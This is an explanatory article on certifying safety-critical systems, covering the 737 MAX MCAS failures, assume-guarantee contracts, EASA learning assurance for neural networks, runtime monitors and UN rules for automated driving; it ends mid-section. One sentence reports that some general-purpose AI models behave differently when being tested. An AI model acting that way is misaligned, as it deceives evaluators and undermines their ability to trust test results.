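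The rating depended on pilots noticing the problem and responding correctly within three seconds. Boeing had tested this in a simulator, but the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US accident investigators, explains that the engineers only moved the stabiliser as MCAS would have done. They didn't simulate the failed sensor, which would also have shaken the control column and produced warnings about speed and altitude. The pilots in the simulator therefore faced only one of the problems that the pilots in the accidents had to handle at once.

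The official accounts of the tests after the 2016 change differ. According to the NTSB, Boeing had pilots reassess the more powerful MCAS in a simulator and kept the same rating. KNKT found that the tests never let the stabiliser move the full 2.5 degrees. Boeing also had earlier evidence that pilots' reaction time was critical. The House report cites an internal assessment, mentioned in a November 2012 email, in which the failure became catastrophic when a pilot took more than ten seconds to react.

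Mechanics had recently fitted a replacement sensor, misaligned by about 21 degrees, to the Lion Air aeroplane that crashed in Indonesia. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about six minutes, until the pilots could no longer correct it. On the aeroplane's previous flight, a different crew had faced the same fault and landed safely after switching off the electric trim. In Ethiopia, the pilots switched it off too, but the aeroplane was already badly out of trim and they had to keep pulling hard on the column. The flight data suggest that somebody switched the electric trim back on about half a minute before the crash, and MCAS acted again.

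An alert that the two sensors disagreed might have helped. Boeing intended it to be standard, but a software mistake made it work only if the airline had bought an optional gauge. According to KNKT, neither Boeing nor the FAA noticed this before the aeroplane entered service.

#### How the assessment was split up

After the crashes, the FAA asked experts from NASA and ten aviation authorities to examine the certification. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) found that nobody had assessed MCAS as a complete function. Boeing had spread the safety analysis over several documents and reused parts of it from the previous 737 without checking carefully enough that they still applied. The analysis also covered the software requirements only up to revision C, but Boeing added the low-speed function in revision D and the FAA certified revision E.

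When Boeing added MCAS to the 737, it reused an earlier analysis of what would happen if one angle-of-attack sensor stopped working and the other gave false readings. Its engineers had treated the two failures as independent, so they judged the combination extremely unlikely. They did not update the analysis for MCAS because this worst case was already catastrophic. But MCAS needed only one false reading to activate, so a single failure that had been manageable on the old 737 became deadly on the new one.

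An inspector general found that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the more powerful MCAS but key certification engineers did not (Los Angeles Times, *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds*, 2020). The FAA had also delegated approval of the MCAS safety documents to Boeing. According to the House report, an employee warned in notes of a 2013 meeting at Boeing that if the company emphasised that MCAS was new, "there may be greater certification and training impact". Boeing replied that it had repeatedly told the FAA about MCAS by name and had described it as new.

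The Department of Transportation OIG (2021) later concluded that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process, but that the FAA had significantly misunderstood MCAS. The international experts also warned that complying with every rule does not necessarily make a complex aircraft safe. The limits of the rules explain only part of what happened, since ordinary redundancy rules would probably have forced Boeing to use both sensors if it had rated the failure as more serious. But the correct rating depended on how the sensor, the software, the warnings and the pilots would interact, and nobody had tested them together.

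#### What changed afterwards

Boeing changed MCAS so that it compares both sensors, acts only once each time the angle of attack rises too far, and always leaves the pilots enough control to raise the nose. FAA (2020) reports that the agency delegated none of the findings on the redesign and spent more than 60,000 hours on the review. A board of experts who had not worked on the original certification accepted a new, integrated safety assessment. According to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), Boeing carried out this assessment by working down from the functions of the whole aeroplane, and checked the result by working up from failures of individual parts.

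The integrated review also found an extremely rare computer failure, separate from the sensor problem, that would have required the pilots to respond quickly. Boeing added a monitor that automatically shuts down the false commands, a protection that the earlier, divided assessment had not led to.

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which restricted delegation. Under the Act, the FAA must also require a system safety assessment for every significant change to a large airliner's design. The assessment must consider effects on the whole aeroplane, use realistic pilot reaction times, and account for later significant changes. Manufacturers must also tell the FAA about any system that can change the flight path without a pilot's command. These rules address the main gaps in the MCAS assessment, but they still require a judgement about which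 changes are significant.

### How engineers reuse approvals

Reassessing everything after every change would be very expensive, so engineers have developed ways to reuse earlier work on the parts. The most explicit is an assume-guarantee contract, which states what a component is guaranteed to do and under what conditions.

Suppose a driverless shuttle has a top speed of 10 metres per second (36 km/h). Its planner decides when to brake, and a separate unit applies the brakes. Their contracts might be:

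| Component | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | It learns of a person in the road at least 20 m ahead | It orders full braking within 0.5 seconds, at no more than 10 m/s |
| Brakes | The order comes at no more than 10 m/s, on a road with normal grip | The shuttle stops within 12 m |

The planner's guarantee about speed satisfies the brakes' assumption about speed. The shuttle travels up to 5 m before the planner commands braking and up to 12 m afterwards, so it stops within 17 m, leaving a margin of 3 m. An engineer can replace the brakes without re-examining the planner, as long as the new brakes have the same contract or a better one. Somebody else has to guarantee the two remaining assumptions, about the grip of the road and the warning at 20 m.

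Contracts protect only against problems somebody has written down. If a new brake unit draws so much current that the planner's computer restarts, both contracts may omit the problem. The nursery gate had the same weakness, because nobody had written down the assumption that a clear beam meant a clear gateway.

#### Safety elements out of context

ISO 26262, the main international standard for the safety of electronics in road vehicles, applies a similar idea to "safety elements out of context", which are parts that suppliers develop without a particular car in mind. The supplier of a brake-control chip, for example, might assume that the car will detect within 50 milliseconds if the chip stops sending signals. The supplier designs the chip on that basis and lists the assumption in a safety manual.

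The car maker must then check every assumption against the real car. If detection takes 80 milliseconds in that car, the maker has to change the car, ask the supplier to change the chip, or show that the longer delay is still safe. The supplier's evidence remains useful, but it is not approval for that car.

#### Modular avionics

Older airliners had a separate computer for almost every function. Many newer ones run several functions on shared computers. DO-297, an RTCA guidance document, describes how to approve such a system in stages. The authority can accept the computer module, then each application, then the combined set of modules and applications, and finally its installation in the aircraft. DO-297 also covers changing a module or application and reusing one in another aircraft.

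Partitioning gives each application on a shared computer its own memory and its own share of processing time. If the cabin-lighting program crashes, it can't slow down the fuel gauges or overwrite their data. Engineers can then replace the lighting program without repeating all the work on the fuel gauges. But partitioning does not protect an application from false information. If the fuel gauges receive a wrong but plausible reading from a sensor, they will display it.

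### Why this is harder for learned components

The shuttle also needs a component that finds people in camera images, and this one is learned. Its developers can't guarantee that it will report every person at 20 m. They can only say what share of the people at that distance it reported in their test images. Zietsman (2026), in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, quotes a report on neural networks in aviation that calls the link between requirements and implementation "statistical rather than deterministic".

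Engineers can still combine a statistical guarantee with others by adding the failure rates. If the detector misses at most 1 person in 500 and the brakes fail at most once in 100,000 braking commands, the upper limit for the chain is about 1 failure in 500, even if the failures are not independent. Better brakes would hardly lower this limit. It holds only if the planner works correctly and the detector receives images like those in the test.

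An update elsewhere can break that condition. Suppose the detector misses 1 person in 1,000 in bright images and 1 in 50 in dark ones. In the test, 5% of the people appeared in dark images:

0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.02 ≈ 0.002, or about 1 in 500

The camera supplier then changes the exposure to reduce glare. The images still meet the camera's specification, but 40% of the people now appear in dark ones:

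0.60 × 0.001 + 0.40 × 0.02 = 0.0086, or about 1 in 116

The detector now misses more than four times as many people, although nobody has changed it and the camera has passed its own tests. The planner can cause a similar shift. If an update makes the shuttle drive closer to parked vans, more people in the camera's view will be partly hidden.

The detector's contract could in principle include an assumption about its input, but this is difficult to write. Unlike a speed limit of 10 m/s, "images similar to the test set" is not easy to check, because two sets of images can have the same brightness and still differ in ways that affect the detector. Engineers can program an alarm for images that look unusual, but a small change in the images may not trigger it.

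A cautious approval could suspend the guarantee after any change to the input until somebody shows that it still holds. Zietsman describes a similar rule in DO-330, which covers software tools that engineers use in certification. If a tool's operating environment changes, the applicant must show that the new environment is equivalent or qualify the tool again. For the shuttle, this would mean testing the detector on images from the updated camera before using the two together. That test would have caught the exposure problem, but many of the tests required under such a rule would find nothing.

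### How ISO/PAS 8800 divides the work

Car makers have had guidance on learned components since 2024 in ISO/PAS 8800. It is a publicly available specification, a kind of document that ISO can issue faster than a full standard. Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, explain the three levels it uses, which in the shuttle would look like this:

| Level | Meaning | Example in the shuttle |
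|---|---|---|
| AI system | An element that contains one or more AI components | Everything that turns camera images into reports of people |
| AI component | A model, or a step that prepares its input or processes its output | The program that shrinks each image |
| AI model | The part that draws conclusions from input | The trained network with its weights |

ISO/PAS 8800 covers the AI system as a whole and the model. ISO 26262 still covers the complete vehicle function and the conventional components, including those inside the AI system. These terms do not carry over to legislation. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) notes that ISO/PAS 8800 defines "AI system" more narrowly than the EU AI Act does.

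The division lets engineers keep using established methods for conventional software, but it also separates parts that interact in important ways. The program that shrinks the images falls under ISO 26262. After an update, it might pass every test under that standard but slightly blur distant people, making the network miss them. Somebody has to test the program and the network together, and the assessment of the AI system is the natural place to do it.

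According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that engineers have already turned the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into measurable targets for the AI component. Engineers have not yet done this for Level 3 cars, which drive themselves in some conditions while the driver stays ready to take over. Without such a target, nobody can say whether a component that fails to detect 1 person in 500 is good enough.

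Skoglund and colleagues explain that when the AI system can't meet its target, the engineers may have to revise the requirements for the vehicle around it. If the shuttle's detector were reliable only up to 12 m, the designers could reduce the top speed to 7 m/s (about 25 km/h). The shuttle would travel up to 3.5 m before the planner triggered the brakes and, with the same braking force, about 5.9 m afterwards, so it would stop within about 9.4 m. The planner and the brakes would need new contracts, but nobody would have to retrain the network.

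Another option is to add a simple conventional monitor that can overrule the learned component. Skoglund and colleagues studied a network that estimates how much charge is left in an electric car's battery. A wrong estimate could lead to overcharging and, in the worst case, a fire. In their design, a monitor measures voltage and temperature and blocks the estimate if the battery is leaving its safe range, so most of the safety requirements apply to the monitor, which is much easier to verify. They warn that safety still depends partly on the network unless the monitor can catch all of the network's failures. A thermometer can show that a battery is overheating even if the network is wrong, but a monitor for the shuttle's detector would need its own way of finding people to tell that the detector had missed someone.

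## Evidence for learned components: testing and learning assurance

A developer can use a few thousand photographs to check that a pedestrian detector misses at most 1 person in 500. But no test is long enough to confirm aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Developers of conventional software therefore document how carefully they specified, wrote and checked the program. Several of those checks do not work on a neural network, so EASA has proposed learning assurance, which covers the data and the training as well as the code.

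### How long a test has to be

Suppose a component fails at random, at a constant average rate of λ failures per hour. The chance that it runs for n hours without failing is e^(−λn). An engineer who has seen no failures in n hours can ask how high the rate could be before this result becomes surprising. Engineers usually set the threshold at 5%:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n

If the true rate were higher than 3/n, the component would have had less than a 5% chance of getting through the test. Engineers therefore call 3/n the 95% upper bound. The table applies it to the failure limits for large aeroplanes:

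| Severity | Limit per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for one unit running non-stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4 months |
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 34 years |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 3,400 years |
| Catastrophic | 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 340,000 years |

Testing 10,000 units at once would still take 34 years to reach 3 billion hours. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the test has to run nearly 60% longer. If the developer then fixes the fault, that creates a new version, and the count of test hours arguably starts again.

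The same rule works for images. If a detector finds the person in each of 1,500 independent photographs, its developer can claim with 95% confidence that it misses at most 1 person in 500. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second produces 1,500 in under a minute, but these are not independent, because they may all show the same person in the same light. The test must also resemble real use, and the component must behave the same way in tests as in use. Some general-purpose AI models behave differently when they are being tested.

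In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued that nobody can measure the reliability of life-critical software by experiment. They found that fixing errors as they appear and extrapolating from the improvement also takes far too long to reach very low failure rates. A developer could instead run several separately written programs and multiply their failure rates, but this is valid only if the programs fail independently. Showing that they do takes about as much testing as measuring the combination. Butler and Finelli claimed only that testing can't show that software is this reliable, not that such software is impossible.

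### Test miles for driverless cars

In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research organisation, applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. There were about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles on American roads. A company would need to drive its cars about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. This would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

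This looked impractical at the time, but fleets have since become much larger. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, said in February 2026 that its cars had driven nearly 200 million miles without a human driver.

Even 275 million miles would not be conclusive. Cars as safe as the average driver would be expected to have about three deaths over that distance, so they would have only a 5% chance of completing it without one. Someone also has to decide which deaths count. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo taxi, and a person died. Waymo's cars also drove those miles with many versions of the software, mostly in cities with mild weather, while the American average includes icy country roads.

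### Using earlier evidence to shorten the test

The 3/n rule ignores everything known about the component before the test. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Peter Bishop, Bev Littlewood and colleagues set out in 2011, uses the assessor's prior confidence but assumes the worst about anything the assessor has not specified.

Suppose a driverless shuttle may fail dangerously at most once in 10,000 hours. Testing alone would take 30,000 failure-free hours. After studying the design and the simulations, the assessor is 90% confident that the shuttle is ten times better than required, failing at most once in 100,000 hours. The method then makes two pessimistic assumptions. If the assessor is right, the rate is exactly 1 in 100,000. If the assessor is wrong, the rate is only just over the limit of 1 in 10,000, because an unsafe shuttle would then have its best chance of passing the test. After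 8,300 hours without a failure:

- Right, and no failures: 0.9 × e^(−0.083) ≈ 0.828
- Wrong, and no failures: 0.1 × e^(−0.83) ≈ 0.044
- Chance that the shuttle meets the limit: 0.828 ÷ (0.828 + 0.044) ≈ 95%

The earlier evidence reduced the test from 30,000 hours to 8,300. But if the assessor had been only 50% confident at the start, the test would have taken about 32,700 hours, so the method would have saved no time.

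The result therefore depends heavily on whether 90% was a reasonable figure. For conventional equipment, an assessor may be able to base it on how similar products have performed. Assessors have much less past evidence linking how a network is trained to how often it fails in use. The method also doesn't make the most demanding claims practical to test. If the limit is one failure in a billion hours and the assessor is 90% confident that the component is ten times better, the test would still take 830 million hours.

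### Why software certification does not fit a neural network

Under DO-178C, the current edition of the aviation software guidance, developers break down what the system must do into requirements detailed enough to code from. They record which requirement each piece of code implements and write tests for each requirement. They then measure structural coverage, meaning how much of the code the tests have run. If no test runs a piece of code, a test or requirement may be missing, or the code may perform a function nobody asked for. The guidance does not require a measured failure rate.

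This works well for a rule such as "if the aeroplane is below 500 feet and the wheels are up, sound the horn", because an engineer can find the lines of code that implement it and test both conditions.

A neural network multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function, repeating these steps many times. A few hundred lines of code can do this, and a programmer can trace them to requirements such as "multiply these two tables of numbers". But what the network recognises depends on its weights, which may number ten million. Training adjusts all the weights together, so no engineer can say which requirement a particular weight implements.

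Structural coverage fails for a similar reason. One photograph of an empty runway can run nearly every line of the program, so the developer could report almost complete coverage without testing whether the network recognises an aircraft. In 2017, researchers proposed measuring how many of the network's neurons the tests activate. Harel-Canada and colleagues found in 2020 that tests designed to increase this neuron coverage tended to find fewer defects and used less natural images.

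Much of DO-178C remains useful. EASA expects developers to apply existing software guidance to the program that runs the network on the aircraft. Learning assurance covers the network's weights and training data, which that guidance cannot address.

### EASA's learning assurance, step by step

The most detailed published version of learning assurance is in Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper on machine learning, from 2024. EASA wants developers to show that the component meets its requirements and works on new data and in difficult conditions. Engineers often draw ordinary development as a V, with requirements going down one side and tests coming up the other. EASA adds steps for data and training in the middle, which turns the V into a W.

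Suppose a company develops a camera system that reads the signs beside taxiways and shows pilots which runway they are approaching.

#### Defining the operating conditions

The company first describes the conditions in which the whole system will work, such as day and night, visibility above 400 metres and taxiing speeds up to 30 knots. It then writes a more detailed operational design domain for the learned component, including camera properties such as brightness, contrast and blur from vibration. One limit can depend on another. For example, the network might have to read signs at 100 metres by day but only 60 metres by night.

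In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) explain that experts can often set the range of a single condition easily but find it almost impossible to specify how conditions affect one another, especially where weather is involved. They propose defining the operational domain from data instead, by drawing a region around the recorded conditions. This captures combinations that an expert might forget, but the company needs recordings good enough to define the domain.

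The system also has to detect when it leaves the domain, which EASA acknowledges is much harder for images than for a simple measurement such as visibility.

#### Collecting and checking the data

Next, the company writes requirements for where each image came from, how accurate its label must be, and whether the images represent the whole domain. It divides the images into three sets, one to train the network, one to choose between versions, and one for the final test. For safety-related uses, no image in the test set may appear in the other two.

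Engineers can check for gaps by dividing the domain into boxes and counting the images in each. Three kinds of light, four ranges of visibility, five distances and four viewing angles make 240 boxes. The company might find that it has no images of a distant sign at dusk in fog.

The number of boxes grows quickly. Eight conditions with five ranges each would give 390,625 boxes, and the company is unlikely to fill them all. EASA expects the network's evaluation to include results for every pair of conditions, which here means only 700 combinations of ranges. As with combinations of software versions, testing pairs can miss a problem that occurs only when three conditions combine.

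Some differences between images cannot be sorted into a fixed set of categories. For example, a sign might stand in front of a bright advertisement, and nobody can list every possible background. EASA concludes that checking whether data are complete usually takes several methods and a lot of expert judgement, so two assessors could reasonably disagree about whether the same set of images is complete.

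#### Training the network

Before training, the company records the network's design, the training method, the settings and the performance it expects. Afterwards it keeps the results and shows that repeating the training gives a similar network. If small changes in the data or the random starting weights produced very different networks, good test results for one of them might be partly luck.

EASA does not accept components that keep learning in service, because the network in the aircraft would gradually become different from the one the company tested.

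#### Verifying the trained model

The company now runs the network on the test set. If the results are poor and the developers change the network in response, they may need a new test set, because they have started to fit their work to the old one. They also test the network on images with small disturbances, such as camera noise, and on images of snow and fog, unusual images, and images deliberately altered to mislead it.

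EASA also asks for a generalisation bound, a limit on how much worse the network may perform on new data than on the data its developers used. One classic formula is:

gap < √[(d × ln(2N ÷ d) + ln(1 ÷ δ)) ÷ N]

Here N is the number of training images, d measures how flexible the type of network is, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. Suppose N and d are both one million and δ is 5%. The gap is then less than √0.693, or about 0.83. The developer could promise only that the error rate on new images will be at most 83 percentage points higher than in training, which is useless. Guaranteeing a gap of at most one percentage point would take about 124 billion images.

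EASA accepts that such bounds are usually too loose for large networks. A developer can get a much tighter bound from the test set, because that bound does not depend on how flexible the network is. With 10,000 independent test images, a standard bound on the gap is about 1.2 percentage points. But to show that errors are as rare as 1 in 100,000, the 3/n rule applies again, and the developer needs 300,000 images without an error.

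#### Moving the model to the aircraft

The company probably trained the network on powerful computers that would not fit in an aircraft. To shrink the network, engineers may round its weights or remove some of them. This can change what the network does, so they have to assess the effect and verify the smaller version. They then run the test set again on the aircraft's computer and explain any differences from the earlier results.

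The hardware itself can be a problem. Graphics processors run neural networks quickly, but EASA says existing guidance does not cover some of their features, such as the complex ways that simultaneous tasks can delay one another.

#### Linking the results to the safety assessment

The test results then go to the engineers who assess the safety of the whole aircraft. Suppose the network misreads 1 sign in 1,000, and the aircraft passes ten important signs on a two-hour flight. The network would then misread one sign every 100 flights, or every 200 flight hours. If a misreading has a "major" effect, the limit is one every 100,000 flight hours, so the network's error rate is 500 times too high for it to work alone.

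The designers could compare each reading with the aircraft's position on an airport map. This check would have to catch all but 1 in 500 misreadings and fail independently of the network. Adding it may be much easier than making the network misread 500 times less often.

The assessment continues in service. The system records data so that the company can compare real performance with the test results and investigate incidents. For example, if an airport installs signs with a new kind of lighting, an increase in misreadings should show that the original data no longer represent operating conditions.

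### How much authority the AI has

EASA also classifies systems by how much they leave to people. EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, describes four levels:

| AI level | Who decides and acts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0: information automation | The system processes information in the background, with no link to a decision | Sorting sensor data |
| 1: assistance | A person decides, with help from the system | Suggesting a radio frequency for the pilot to confirm |
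| 2: cooperation or collaboration | The system can decide and act, but a person oversees it and can override it | A virtual co-pilot that shares tasks with the pilot |
| 3: advanced automation | The system acts with little or no human intervention | Drones whose supervisor steps in only when necessary |

These levels are separate from the assurance levels A to D, which depend on how serious a failure would be. A Level 1 system that suggests a safe altitude could need a high assurance level, because a tired pilot might accept a wrong suggestion. A Level 3 robot that inspects the inside of an empty hangar might need only a low one.

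### Where the rules stand

The concept paper is guidance rather than law, but EASA has already applied its concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, according to its AI roadmap. The FAA also used special conditions for the Boeing 787's batteries.

EASA began turning the guidance into rules on 10 November 2025 with a formal proposal, NPA 2025-07. The proposal is meant to bring the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into aviation. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that it covers Levels 1 and 2, and that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general framework to each area of aviation. EASA's list of its recent AI work for the conference in September 2026 included the first proposal but not a second. Until the second becomes law, the general requirements will not be fully connected to the rules under which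 EASA approves an aircraft or a radar display.

EASA says in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that it deliberately limits how critical an AI system may be at first and does not permit learning during operation. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that AI must meet the same standards as any other aircraft system and that "black box" systems are unsuitable for safety-critical work. It also wants people to keep all decision-making authority, which would rule out much of Level 2. The demand for equal standards is reasonable if it means an equal level of safety, which is also EASA's aim, but the evidence must differ because nobody can trace a network's weights to requirements.

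On 3 June 2026, EASA published a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper. EASA (2026) says the proposal adds Level 3 and two more kinds of AI: reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which reasons from stated facts and rules. The comment period closed on 12 August.

A blog post, *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), describes two ideas in the draft that could make approval easier. If an AI system demonstrably makes flying safer overall, its developer could apply to reduce the required assurance level by one step, though not for failures with catastrophic effects. Developers could also run a system in "shadow operations", where a sign reader, for example, might record its readings on ordinary flights without showing them to the pilots. This would provide realistic test data at little risk, but not data on how pilots would react to the readings.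 Reducing the assurance level is harder to justify, because the developer would have to estimate the safety benefit before the system had been in service for long, and an optimistic estimate would lead to less checking.

The industry is also writing its own standard, ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, through a joint group of the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE. It is meant to describe a development process that authorities can accept, much as they accept DO-178C for ordinary software. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) still called the standard "forthcoming" and used its earlier number, AS6983. Without the standard, each company has to agree separately with the authority on much of its evidence.

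### Why approval stops at level C

Under Issue 02, EASA will at first limit networks that learn from labelled examples to assurance levels C and D. Components that learn from unlabelled data are limited to level D. These limits exclude learned components whose failure could have hazardous or catastrophic effects, unless something else in the aircraft limits those effects.

EASA gives two reasons: there is little experience with its guidance in real operations, and nobody has yet found acceptable ways to meet some of the hardest objectives, such as those on generalisation bounds. Formal verification, in which a program proves mathematically that a network behaves correctly, could eventually help, but EASA says current methods seem limited to small regions around particular inputs. A proof might show that the sign reader gives the same answer when one photograph is made slightly darker, but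 it would not cover any other photograph.

For now, EASA also does not let designers lower the assurance level inside an AI component by using two different programs, as they sometimes can with conventional software. This is sensible because separately trained networks often make the same mistakes.

### What demonstrations have achieved

#### Reading runway signs

In one of the most complete demonstrations, Konstantin Dmitriev and colleagues built a real version of the sign reader, a network that finds and reads airport signs in camera images, and checked which existing aviation objectives it could meet. They first aimed for level D. To reach level C, they used two networks with different designs, so that one could reveal the other's errors.

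Christensen and colleagues cite this work as evidence that learned components can be compatible with conventional assurance up to level C. However, it is a research result, and no authority has approved the system based on it. The two networks may also make the same errors, for example if the training data for both lacked photographs of snow-covered signs. EASA's rule against reducing assurance levels inside an AI component could also be an obstacle in Europe.

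#### Proving properties of collision-avoidance networks

Much of the research on higher levels uses ACAS X, a family of collision avoidance systems for aircraft. Its designers calculated the best advice for each situation in advance and stored it in a table. The horizontal table for ACAS Xu, the version for drones, takes up more than 2 gigabytes even after being reduced by a factor of about 180, but a recent flight management computer has only 512 megabytes of memory. Researchers therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the table in much less space.

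In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues used the program Reluplex to check ten properties of early ACAS Xu networks. One was that the network should not report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Unlike a test, a proof of such a property covers every input in the stated range. But the time needed for a proof can grow exponentially with the size of the network. A network can also satisfy all ten properties and still give bad advice in a situation that none of them covers. According to Christensen and colleagues, a later comparison of verification methods found none that was both complete and able to handle large networks.

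#### Storing the correct answer for every known error

With a safety net, engineers do not have to prove that the network is right. They compare the network with the original table and store the correct advice wherever the two disagree. In flight, the system checks this list of exceptions first and uses the stored advice if the current situation is on it. Otherwise, it uses the network's advice.

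In 2021, Mathieu Damour and colleagues combined a neural network with a lookup table for a simplified ACAS Xu. They divided the possible situations into 304,000 boxes, used verification tools on each, and kept the table's entries wherever the tools could not confirm that the network agreed with the table.

Christensen and colleagues tested safety nets more systematically, on simplified open-source versions of the horizontal and vertical systems. They varied the number and size of the networks' layers and other design choices, trained each combination five times, and checked the networks at every point of the grid on which the tables are based. The totals and error counts below follow from their figures:

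| | Horizontal advice | Vertical advice |
|---|---|---|
| Number of networks | 40 | 9 |
| Situations checked | About 2.2 million | About 36.5 million |
| Networks agreed with the table | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Errors stored in the safety net | About 7,500 | About 810,000 |
| Total size | 4.8 MiB | 223 MiB |

Both would fit in current flight computers. Because the safety net corrects every disagreement, the combined system matches the table at every grid point, and a less accurate network only makes the list of exceptions longer. The researchers trained and tested the networks on the same data. This would normally be a serious mistake, but here they wanted the networks to memorise the table, and there were no new grid points to handle.

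When a real situation falls between grid points, the system uses the nearest point, and the guarantee does not show that the resulting advice is right. The earlier method with boxes covered continuous regions, but for a narrower set of situations. The simplified horizontal system also assumes that both aircraft fly at a constant 200 feet per second. The researchers estimate that a grid for the full ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion situations for each part of the system, compared with 53,792 in their version, so its safety net would be much larger.

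Christensen and colleagues argue that the design meets several of EASA's hardest objectives. For example, the gap between training and use is zero at the grid points, so they do not need a statistical bound. The argument is strong, but the system has not received an assurance level on that basis. Wrong advice could cause a mid-air collision, so a real product would probably need level A or B. EASA's initial limit excludes learned components at those levels, even with a safety net.

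A safety net also needs a correct answer for every possible input. ACAS X has these answers because its designers had already calculated them in a table. No such table exists for every possible photograph of a runway sign, so the sign reader can't use this method.

#### Switching to a simple fallback

A more widely usable design combines a conventional monitor, like the one for the electric car's battery, with a simple fallback that takes over before the situation becomes dangerous. Engineers develop both parts to a high assurance level and often call the design a simplex architecture or run-time assurance.

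Suppose a network steers a delivery drone that must not cross the edge of a field. The drone flies at 15 metres per second and can brake at 3 metres per second squared. The monitor needs half a second to react, during which the drone travels 7.5 metres, and braking takes another 37.5 metres. If the monitor orders the drone to stop and hover whenever it is flying towards an edge 45 metres away, the drone will stay inside the field even if the network steers straight for the edge.

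The argument works because the monitor can measure the drone's position without the network and because hovering is safe. It also assumes that wind does not push the drone along while it brakes, so the designers would need to add a margin for wind. An airliner can't stop in mid-air, and a car that brakes hard on a motorway may be hit from behind. Their fallback has to keep flying or driving safely for a while, and it may need to recognise other traffic to do so. If it uses a learned component for this, the developer needs evidence for that component too.

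## Approving automated driving systems

No test track can reproduce every situation a car will meet on the road, so the UN rules adopted in June 2026 require the manufacturer to provide a safety case before the car goes on sale. The United States lets manufacturers certify their own cars and intervenes later, while Britain has passed a law that makes a named company responsible for how the car drives.

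All these rules depend on who is driving. With driver assistance, the person behind the wheel remains the driver, even if the car steers, brakes and changes lanes by itself. If the system misses a red light, the driver is supposed to brake. With an automated driving system, the car does all the driving within its operational design domain. The person may look away, or there may be no one on board, so the system has to work without anyone watching the road.

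### Two votes in Geneva

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body where governments agree on technical rules, adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems. The forum needed two votes because the main car markets belong to different agreements. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that more than half of the 62 parties to a 1958 agreement took part in one vote and agreed unanimously. In the other, 13 countries, including the United States, Canada and China, added the same requirements to a 1998 agreement.

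| | UN Regulation No. 185 | Global Technical Regulation No. 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 1958 | 1998 |
| Legal effect | Binding on the countries that apply it | A template that each country has to turn into its own rules |
| Recognition | Other countries accept an approval | None |
| Start | About 30 January 2027, unless too many countries object | Whenever a country adopts it |

Under the formal notice to the parties dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026), Regulation 185 takes effect after six months unless more than one-fifth of them (at least 13 of the 62) object. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* had put the wait at about a month, but the formal notice takes precedence.

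The 1998 agreement leaves countries more freedom. Each party should start to incorporate some or all of the text into its national rules, or explain in writing why it can't, according to the US road safety agency NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs' record of the negotiations, *ADS* (2026), shows that China has told the UN its regulation will follow the text but add more detailed requirements.

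Both sets of rules cover cars that let the driver look away only on a motorway and taxis with no driver, but not driver assistance. The forum also amended about 90 older regulations so that they work for vehicles without a steering wheel or pedals. The EU already had type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). In *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Inside Global Tech expects the EU to add Regulation 185 to its framework soon.

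### How an approval under Regulation 185 works

A laboratory tests a headlamp for approval by measuring its beam and comparing the result with fixed limits. A similar test for automated driving might send a child-sized dummy into the road in front of the car, always from the same side and at the same speed. Manufacturers would soon learn to pass it, and passing would be little evidence of how the car would respond to a child on a scooter. Japan's representative told the forum in March 2026 that the new rules therefore rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026).

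Suppose a company wants approval for a driverless shuttle that runs between a station and a hospital at up to 36 km/h.

#### Auditing the company

The company needs a safety management system that covers the shuttle from design until the last vehicle is retired, and the authority audits it. An auditor might ask who can stop the whole fleet at night and how long that takes. This audit resembles those of the breast-implant maker PIP, where auditors examined procedures and missed the fraud, but Regulation 185 also requires evidence about the particular driving system.

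#### Making the tests credible

The company tests the shuttle in simulation, on a track and on real roads. It can simulate a million pedestrians stepping into the road, which would take years to test with dummies. But if the simulated shuttle stopped within 17 metres and the real one needed 19 on a wet track, the simulator would record some collisions as near misses. The rules set credibility criteria for test environments, including virtual ones, so the company has to show that simulated and real runs agree before it relies on the simulated ones.

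#### Writing the safety case

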